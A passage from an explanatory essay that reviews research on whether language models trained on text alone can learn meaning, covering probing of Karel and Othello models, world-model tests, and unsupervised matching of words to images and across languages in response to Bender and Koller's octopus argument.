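that contains all such pairs. Imagine training a language model on all the well-formed Java code on the website GitHub, without a compiler and without sample inputs and outputs for any program. Then ask it to execute a program and give the correct result. Bender and Koller admit that this test is "ridiculous", and say that this is their point. A system that had learned what Java means could run Java, but in their view the code alone does not include information on how to do so.

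Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, ran a similar experiment. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. The five commands in their version move the robot forward, turn it left or right, and put down or pick up a marker. They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands and trained a model to predict text built from them. For each program, the text gave five pairs of grids, showing the world before and after the program ran, followed by the program. The text never showed the grid partway through a program.

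Given new pairs of grids, the trained model wrote a program that turned the first grid in every pair into the second 92.4 per cent of the time. Jin and Rinard probed the model's activations at each step of the unfinished program for the robot's position, its direction and whether there was an obstacle in front of it. A linear probe had an average accuracy of 63.2 per cent, and a two-layer probe 82.3 per cent. In the second half of training, the probes' accuracy rose closely in step with the share of correct programs.

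The two-layer probe may itself have learned what the commands do, using activations that held only a record of the starting grids and the commands so far. To test this, Jin and Rinard trained new probes to read off the states that would result if the commands had different effects. If the activations held only that record, the new probes should have done as well as the original. They did worse, which suggests that the network had already partly interpreted the commands.

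This is weaker evidence than the Othello edits, because the control did not change the network's activations and so could not show that the network used them. The model also showed little sign of planning ahead. The best probe predicted the robot's state one command later with 79.2 per cent accuracy, less than the 83.9 per cent from knowing the current state and assuming it would not change. Two commands ahead, the probe beat the same assumption by less than two percentage points.

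The experiment does not refute the Java argument, because every example in its training text included inputs and outputs, and Bender and Koller's imagined model is given neither. The model in the experiment learned the steps between input and output without being shown them.

It does, however, cast doubt on their view that a model could learn from the unit tests in GitHub's code only if its developers had equipped it to interpret them. Jin and Rinard did not equip their model this way. Although they arranged the examples in a regular format, which real code does not have, they trained the model only to predict the grids as tokens, like the rest of the text.

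### What assertions can reveal

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a perfect learner could get from such tests. A typical unit test contains an assertion, a line stating that two expressions have the same value. Their imagined learner can ask whether any two expressions are equal in any context and always receives a true answer, which is far more than a real collection of code could offer. It succeeds if it can assign each expression a representation that lets us tell, in every context, which expressions are equal.

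Their first theorem shows that a finite number of questions is enough if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic. The learner goes through the possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one equal to the expression, then represents the expression by that string's place in the order. "2+2" and "4" therefore get the same number. The learner can identify which expressions are equal, but it has no independent access to their values.

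According to the second theorem, this can become impossible when an expression's value varies with its context, as in any language with variables. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages that differ only in a hidden number M, which may be infinite. Each program in these languages sets a number n and contains a function that checks whether n < M. If M is infinite, the function always returns "true". Suppose the learner asks whether the function equals "true" for various values of n up to a million, and the answer is always yes. M could still be a million and one, in which case the function returns "false" for every larger n. However many questions the learner asks, some finite M would give the same answers as an infinite one.

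The proof is sound, but it gives the octopus argument less support than it seems to. Even a learner that could run these programs could not determine M from any finite number of runs. The difficulty is drawing a conclusion about infinitely many cases from finitely many, which learners with grounding face too. The theorem also requires the learner to make no errors. If n has a known maximum, the learner can find all it needs to know about M with a few questions, halving the range each time. Merrill and colleagues say that they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder.

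### Local rules

Later work has complicated the claim that Othello-GPT represents the state of the board. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe a neuron, found in earlier research, that follows a rule about a few squares at the edge. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is only a rule of thumb, since discs can be on B4 and C4 without A4 having trapped them, and other parts of the network have to correct the mistakes.

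Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. In one of the later layers, short decision trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. They then switched off the neurons that detect one pattern, such as a particular diagonal that makes a move legal. For squares away from the centre, this reduced the move's probability almost to zero in 7.7 per cent of cases where that pattern made it legal, and in 0.76 per cent of cases where a different pattern did. The neurons clearly affect the network's predictions, but the low percentages indicate that it has other ways of finding the move.

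A person who knows Othello applies one rule everywhere on the board, but Othello-GPT seems to have learned the rule piecemeal, with separate neurons for separate places. Nanda and colleagues also found that in the second half of a game, the network often identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer, before its record of the board is fully correct. It may use shortcuts there, since an empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move as the game goes on. Editing this record still worked in late positions, with only 0.112 errors on average. The network keeps a record of the board and uses it, but also relies on rules of thumb to compute the record and sometimes to bypass it. Beckmann and Queloz think language models in general combine mechanisms in this way.

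### Good predictions from bad maps

Othello-GPT's low error rate would have been poor evidence on its own that the model had learned the state of the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

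They therefore devised stricter tests. A model should allow the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state, and different continuations after two that lead to different states. They applied these tests to models trained on directions through Manhattan, each consisting of a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The models scored very well by the usual measures. Nearly all the turns the models predicted were possible, and a probe could read the current intersection from their activations more than 90 per cent of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route in 97 per cent of new cases.

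But this model usually failed to treat two routes to the same place as equivalent. Even a model trained on random journeys failed for half of the states tested. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by that model's directions, it contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Correct directions with random errors added at the model's error rate produced a much more accurate map, so occasional mistakes alone do not explain these faults.

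The faults mattered when Vafa and colleagues forced random detours on the models. The shortest-route model's share of valid journeys fell from 99 to 69 per cent when they replaced one turn in a hundred, and to below 10 per cent when they replaced one in ten. Even at the higher rate, the share hardly fell for the model trained on random journeys.

The Othello results showed a similar contrast. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on the stricter tests and played almost perfectly after forced detours. The one trained on human games failed both, even though the two had looked alike on earlier measures. So the best-known evidence for a world model holds up, but it depends on the training data. Random games include positions that experts avoid, and people's writing is more like the experts' games in this respect. However, the random data sets were also many times larger,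 so these comparisons do not show whether variety or quantity explains the difference.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues later tested how a model handles a new task in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network to predict the paths of planets, which it did accurately even for solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet, which should have been enough if it had learned Newton's mechanics. Its answers instead implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which investigates the cause, notes that this happened even with 20 billion tokens of training data, so a simple shortage of data is an unlikely explanation.

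Kepler predicted orbits without the concept of force, so this result does not show that the network failed to track where the planets were. But Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello models on new tasks, and found that the models tended to group positions by which moves were legal next rather than by the whole board. This counts against the octopus more directly than a wrong answer from GPT-2. A's messages about the catapult and the bear also give the octopus new tasks, and a record of the world that works only for familiar predictions would be of little use to A.

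### From moves to sentences

Some evidence suggests that models of ordinary language have similar structure. Beckmann and Queloz describe a pattern of activity in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in pictures and in descriptions in several languages. When researchers amplified this pattern far beyond its normal range and asked the model about its physical form, the model said that it was the bridge. But Claude 3 Sonnet could process images and had further training, so it is not a form-only model.

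Othello is also an unusually favourable case. The rules and the list of moves fully determine the colour of every square, and every transcript is accurate. Training a network to predict moves well strongly favours reconstructing the board, because nothing else affects which moves are legal. Ordinary text only partly determines the state of the world. If A writes that she has built a catapult, a reader can't tell from her message how big it is or what the beach looks like, and she may be joking.

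Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, suggests that a preference for simple theories could help the octopus. A practically infinite number of theories about the islands would fit the messages, but this preference could rule out most of them, much as it can help astronomers choose between theories of the planets. Conversations about physics would also give the octopus fixed points such as the number π. Guerzhoy concludes that there is no clear reason to think the task impossible. But the street map and the law of gravity were also simple explanations of the data, and the networks that Vafa and colleagues trained did not learn them.

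## Can text alone show which word goes with which thing?

Researchers could interpret Othello-GPT's activations because they had real boards to compare them with, but the octopus has nothing similar to compare the messages with. Even if it worked out from the messages how coconuts, palms and ropes relate to one another, it would still have to discover which word goes with which thing. Bender and Koller's thought experiment about photographs isolates this problem.

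### Photographs without captions

Bender and Koller describe a form-only model trained on English text. Its developers also train it on a huge collection of photographs, using any task that involves only the photographs, with no captions or other link to the text. They then show it a picture of some dogs and ask how many are jumping, or tell it that Kim saw the picture and said "What a cute dog!" and ask what is cute. The correct answer to the first question is a number, and the correct answer to the second is a region of the picture. Bender and Koller consider this test as unfair as asking a model trained only on Java code to run it. The training data includes the word "dog" and pictures of dogs, but nothing that connects them.

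Some critics reply that a learner could find the connection from the structure of the two collections. People write about cats and dogs in similar ways, and about aeroplanes differently. Photographs of cats also look more like photographs of dogs than photographs of aeroplanes do. A network represents each word or image by an *embedding*, a list of numbers, so that similar items lie close together. If the distances among the words resemble the distances among the pictures, a learner could match the two patterns to work out which word goes with which picture.

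### Matching by distance

Let A_ij be the distance between words i and j, and let B hold the distances between pictures in the same way. A pairing π assigns a picture π(i) to each word i. The best pairing is the one that minimises

Σ (A_ij − B_π(i)π(j))²

where the sum runs over all pairs of words. Each term compares the distance between two words with the distance between the pictures assigned to them.

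Take three words with the distances XY = 1, YZ = 2 and XZ = 2.5, and three pictures with the distances qr = 1, pr = 2 and pq = 2.5. There are six possible pairings:

| X | Y | Z | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | r | p | 0 |
| r | q | p | 0.5 |
| p | r | q | 2 |
| p | q | r | 3.5 |
| r | p | q | 3.5 |
| q | p | r | 4.5 |

Only the first fits exactly, so X goes with q, Y with r and Z with p, although nobody has labelled a picture. But the second-best match, which swaps X and Y, is off by only 0.5, so small errors in the distances could make it fit better. If YZ and XZ were equal, and pr and pq were too, the swap would change nothing. No amount of computation could then show whether X goes with q or r, but a single labelled picture of X would.

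A larger vocabulary can make the right pairing stand out more clearly, because each word then has distances to many others. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reports this result from work by Brett Roads and Bradley Love. But the number of possible pairings to search grows quickly, from 3,628,800 for ten words to about 10^158 for a hundred.

### Colours, directions and labelled pictures

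Early experiments tested whether the two patterns are similar at all. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues gave BERT and two related models prompts that mentioned colours such as violet, turquoise and olive. They compared the resulting activations with the colours' positions in CIELAB, a three-dimensional coordinate system for colour. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes the match as modest but statistically significant. Text therefore contains some information about which colours look alike. But the researchers already knew which word went with which colour, so they did not test whether a learner could work out the pairings.

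Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave language models a few examples of what "left" meant in a small grid world, drawn in text, and tested whether the models could then use "right" in a similar world. Smaller models did poorly, but the largest version of GPT-3 succeeded with several concepts that the examples had left out. Its training on text seems to have already captured how the words were related, so a few examples were enough to link them to the grid world.

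In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023) used real photographs and base models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA-2. For each concept, they averaged the embeddings of many pictures, and separately averaged the embeddings of its name in many Wikipedia sentences. They used 70 per cent of the concepts to find the rotation that best mapped the picture embeddings onto the name embeddings, then tested it on the rest. With the best combinations of models, about 64 per cent of the test concepts had their correct name among the 100 nearest words, out of 79,059. The baselines all scored below 1 per cent. Larger language models generally did better.

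This is strong evidence that form-only models learn a structure similar to that of images, but it does not meet the conditions of the photograph test because the rotation came from labelled examples. The vision models that did best had also learned from pictures with category labels.

### Matching without any labelled pair

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to match words to pictures without labelled pairs. They tested more than 30 vision models and 27 language models on four sets of pictures, looking for the pairing with the smallest mismatch in distances. Two of the sets, CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, have only ten categories, such as cats, dogs and aeroplanes, so the researchers could check every pairing. Random guessing gets 10 per cent of categories right, and most models did better. In the best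 cases, DINOv2, a family of vision models trained on images without any text, got 80 per cent right on CIFAR-10 and 100 per cent on CINIC-10.

The researchers had averaged the pictures within each true category, so the pictures were already sorted correctly and the learner only had to name the groups. In a stricter test on CIFAR-10, an algorithm first grouped the pictures by similarity alone. Pairing DINOv2 with one language model then put 51.1 per cent of the pictures in the right category, while pairing it with another put 37.3 per cent there.

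The other two sets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, have 100 categories each. For these, the researchers used the correct pairing to select groups of categories whose words and pictures had similar structures, and hid the pairing from the matching program. The program did well on some of these groups, mostly those with fewer than 40 categories. The best vision model was usually CLIP, which had trained on images together with text. These results show that well-matched groups exist, but a learner without labels would not know which ones they were.

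Matching categories is easier than matching single pictures. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) matched individual photographs with individual captions, after making sure that no photograph's own caption was in the training data. Their method, GeoWarP, sorts each collection into 30 clusters and matches the clusters by their distances. It uses this rough match to assign each picture a provisional caption, finds the rotation that brings these pairs closest together, and then reassigns the captions. Repeating the last two steps many times produces a rotation that can be applied to new pictures.

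To score the rotation, they measured the share of captions that landed closer to a picture than its true caption did. The average error was 15.4 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and text, scores 0.06 per cent. On CIFAR-10, GeoWarP put 69.1 per cent of pictures in the right category, using the same two models that had reached 37.3 per cent in the earlier study. The method also worked when the photographs and captions came from different data sets, though the average error rose to 23.6 per cent.

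A month later, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, made the matching far more reliable by combining several vision models and several text models before looking for a match. GeoWarP failed in 68 of 105 runs when used on one pair of models at a time. The combined version never failed, and its average error was below 1 per cent. Across ten picture-sorting tests, it averaged 19.6 per cent accuracy. The same kind of map reached only 24.7 per cent when fitted with more than 41,000 true pairs, so the combined version learned most of what such a simple map can learn, without using labels.

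The method did no better than chance on medical scans or molecules. In both cases, wrong maps scored better than the maps fitted to true pairs. A more thorough search would not help, because the two structures differ. In the table above, this would correspond to one of the lower rows having the smallest sum.

Even the successful experiments used favourable material. Captions describe what is in a picture, but much of the text on the web does not describe visual scenes, as GeoWarP's developers acknowledge. Most of the text models were sentence encoders, which developers usually train on pairs of related sentences as well as raw text, and Bender and Koller exclude that kind of training from their claim. The photograph test requires both a form-only model and no labelled pairs. The LLaMA-2 experiment met the first condition, and these later experiments met the second.

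### Will larger models match better?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and others proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which says that networks trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow. If so, matching words to things should become easier.

Recent measurements give only partial support. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the agreement between vision and language models falls as researchers compare them on more data, and has levelled off for recent models. Longer captions help only up to a point. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that more capable language models still agree better with vision models if the captions are clean and informative, but that two models trained on the same kind of data agree with each other much more. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language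 Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that part of the mismatch is in the data and will persist at any scale.

Researchers also disagree about what the models share. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for network size and finds that items keep the same close neighbours in both kinds of model, but that the evidence for a shared overall layout largely disappears. GeoWarP's developers instead found that broad clusters match better than close neighbours. Their method starts from those clusters, so its success is good evidence for some shared layout. But a learner that can tell animals from vehicles may still confuse a coconut with a mango.

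### An octopus with a camera

Ramidi and Scharp apply these results to the octopus, which they call the "statistician octopus". If it had a camera, it could compute embeddings for its photographs, try many ways of mapping them onto the embeddings of A's and B's words, and keep the best fit. It might then produce an image of a coconut without having seen one.

They also explain that the two structures should be similar because people experience mountains and trails together, and so write about them together. Since the resemblance between text and pictures comes through human experience, they reject the idea that the shared structure reveals reality at its most fundamental. For example, the word "dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents, although dragons don't exist.

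This is a good answer to the photograph thought experiment, in which the learner has unlimited pictures, but a weaker answer to the original story, in which the octopus has only the cable. Yin and colleagues found that matching depends on the pictures and the text covering similar subjects, so a camera that stayed on the sea floor would not be enough either. It would photograph crabs and coral while A and B wrote about palms and bears.

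### Translation without a dictionary

Unsupervised machine translation learns from separate texts in two languages, without any translated examples. Bender and Koller wrote that if it became as accurate as supervised translation, this would "seem" to contradict their argument.

The first convincing systems appeared in 2018, according to *A Call for More Rigor in Unsupervised Cross-lingual Learning* (2020). *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (2018) describes one of them, which maps sentences from both languages into one space and learns to reconstruct them in either language. Such systems start by matching the embeddings of single words. They then learn to repair damaged sentences and to translate their own output back into the original language.

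Unsupervised methods soon matched supervised ones at translating single words between languages such as English and Spanish. Translating whole sentences was harder. In *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?*, Kim, Graça and Ney (2020) tested ten translation tasks and found that performance dropped severely when the languages were dissimilar or the two sets of texts came from different domains. Unsupervised translation had not yet refuted Bender and Koller by their own standard.

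In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues introduced vec2vec, which translates between the embeddings of different text models without paired examples or access to the model that produced the original embeddings. Ramidi and Scharp report that the translated embeddings had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The translations also preserved enough information to reconstruct part of the original text. However, vec2vec is unreliable. In the GeoWarP comparison its average error was 41 per cent, close to guessing, while a simpler successor and GeoWarP itself made almost no errors. This work shows that different models organise text in much the same way, which is different from translating between languages.

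Yin and colleagues came closer to the original question by fitting their method to English and Chinese sentences from separate halves of a collection of TED talks. The method ranked the correct Chinese sentence first for 89.5 per cent of English sentences, compared with 92.9 per cent for a map fitted with translated pairs. This task is easier than translation, because the method only had to choose from existing sentences. But English and Chinese are very different, and the method scored only 3.4 percentage points lower than the map fitted with translated pairs.

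These results weaken the claim that form carries too little information to link it to anything else. But Bender and Koller may have conceded too much. A system that pairs "coconut" with its Chinese translation has linked one form to another, and might still be unable to recognise a coconut. Unsupervised translation would give the octopus the meaning of Chinese only if it already understood English.

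### What people leave unsaid

Matching also requires the relevant facts to be in the text, and people seldom write down what everyone can see. They are more likely to mention that a banana is green than that an ordinary one is yellow. In *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Cory Paik and colleagues asked people about the typical colours of 521 common objects and compared the answers with language models' predictions. The predictions matched the frequencies in text more closely than they matched people's answers. Models that had also trained on images did better. The text-only models were small by today's standards, and larger ones may have found the missing facts in rarer passages. The result still limits what Abdou's colour experiment can show, because a learner may know that orange lies between red and yellow but be wrong about the colour of a common object.

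In a broader study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared how people and language models rated about 4,400 words on many scales, such as how emotional a word is, how strongly people experience the thing by smell or touch, and which parts of the body they use to act on it. The models' ratings were closest to people's on scales unrelated to the senses or movement, less close on scales for the senses, and least close on scales for movement. Models that had learned from images were closer to people on scales related to vision.

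The models included chatbots with further training, so the gap is not specific to form-only systems. But it suggests text preserves some kinds of structure better than others. The octopus might learn a lot about the social side of A's life but much less about how a rope feels or how to throw a coconut, the sort of knowledge A needs for the catapult.

### When a matching structure counts

Even a perfect match in structure cannot by itself settle what a system represents, because such matches are so easy to find. Three villages 1, 2 and 2.5 kilometres apart fit the words X, Y and Z as well as the three pictures do. Williams gives the example of a frog whose brain activity happens to have the same structure as a group of asteroids in a distant galaxy, though nobody would conclude that the frog is thinking about asteroids.

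The best reply is that a correspondence matters when the system uses it, as Othello-GPT uses its record of the board. For example, certain cells in a rat's brain respond to particular places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. Some models of navigation propose that the rat uses this pattern to find the shortest route. Williams, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, sets two conditions. The system's processing must respond to the relations among its internal states, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the thing represented. The frog's brain fails the second condition because asteroids make no difference to whether the frog catches flies.

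Language models seem to meet the first condition in some cases. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that a model answered a question about Poland's capital by adding a particular vector to its activations, which changed the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The same vector could turn "China" into "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so the vector is only part of the mechanism.

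The second condition is harder to test, because the model may be tracking words rather than places. If "Australia" occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the pattern in text differs from the pattern in the world. Williams proposes editing a model's activations to fit first one pattern and then the other, and checking which edit improves its performance more. A base model's performance is how well it predicts text, so if Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people had heard, a base model that still answered "Warsaw" would be performing well.

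Chen and colleagues came close to this test in 2023. When they pushed a model's activations for a city away from the city's true location, the model became worse at naming the country. But they did not try the rival edit, and they scored answers by whether they were true rather than by how probable they were as text. Williams therefore considers it an open question whether text-only models represent the world or only the statistics of language.

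Blind matching meets both conditions more clearly. The program uses the correspondence between words and pictures to sort photographs, and it sorts them better when the correspondence is closer. But the system consists of a language model, a vision model and a map that researchers fitted between them. The language model supplies a structure that makes the match possible, but it cannot do the matching alone.
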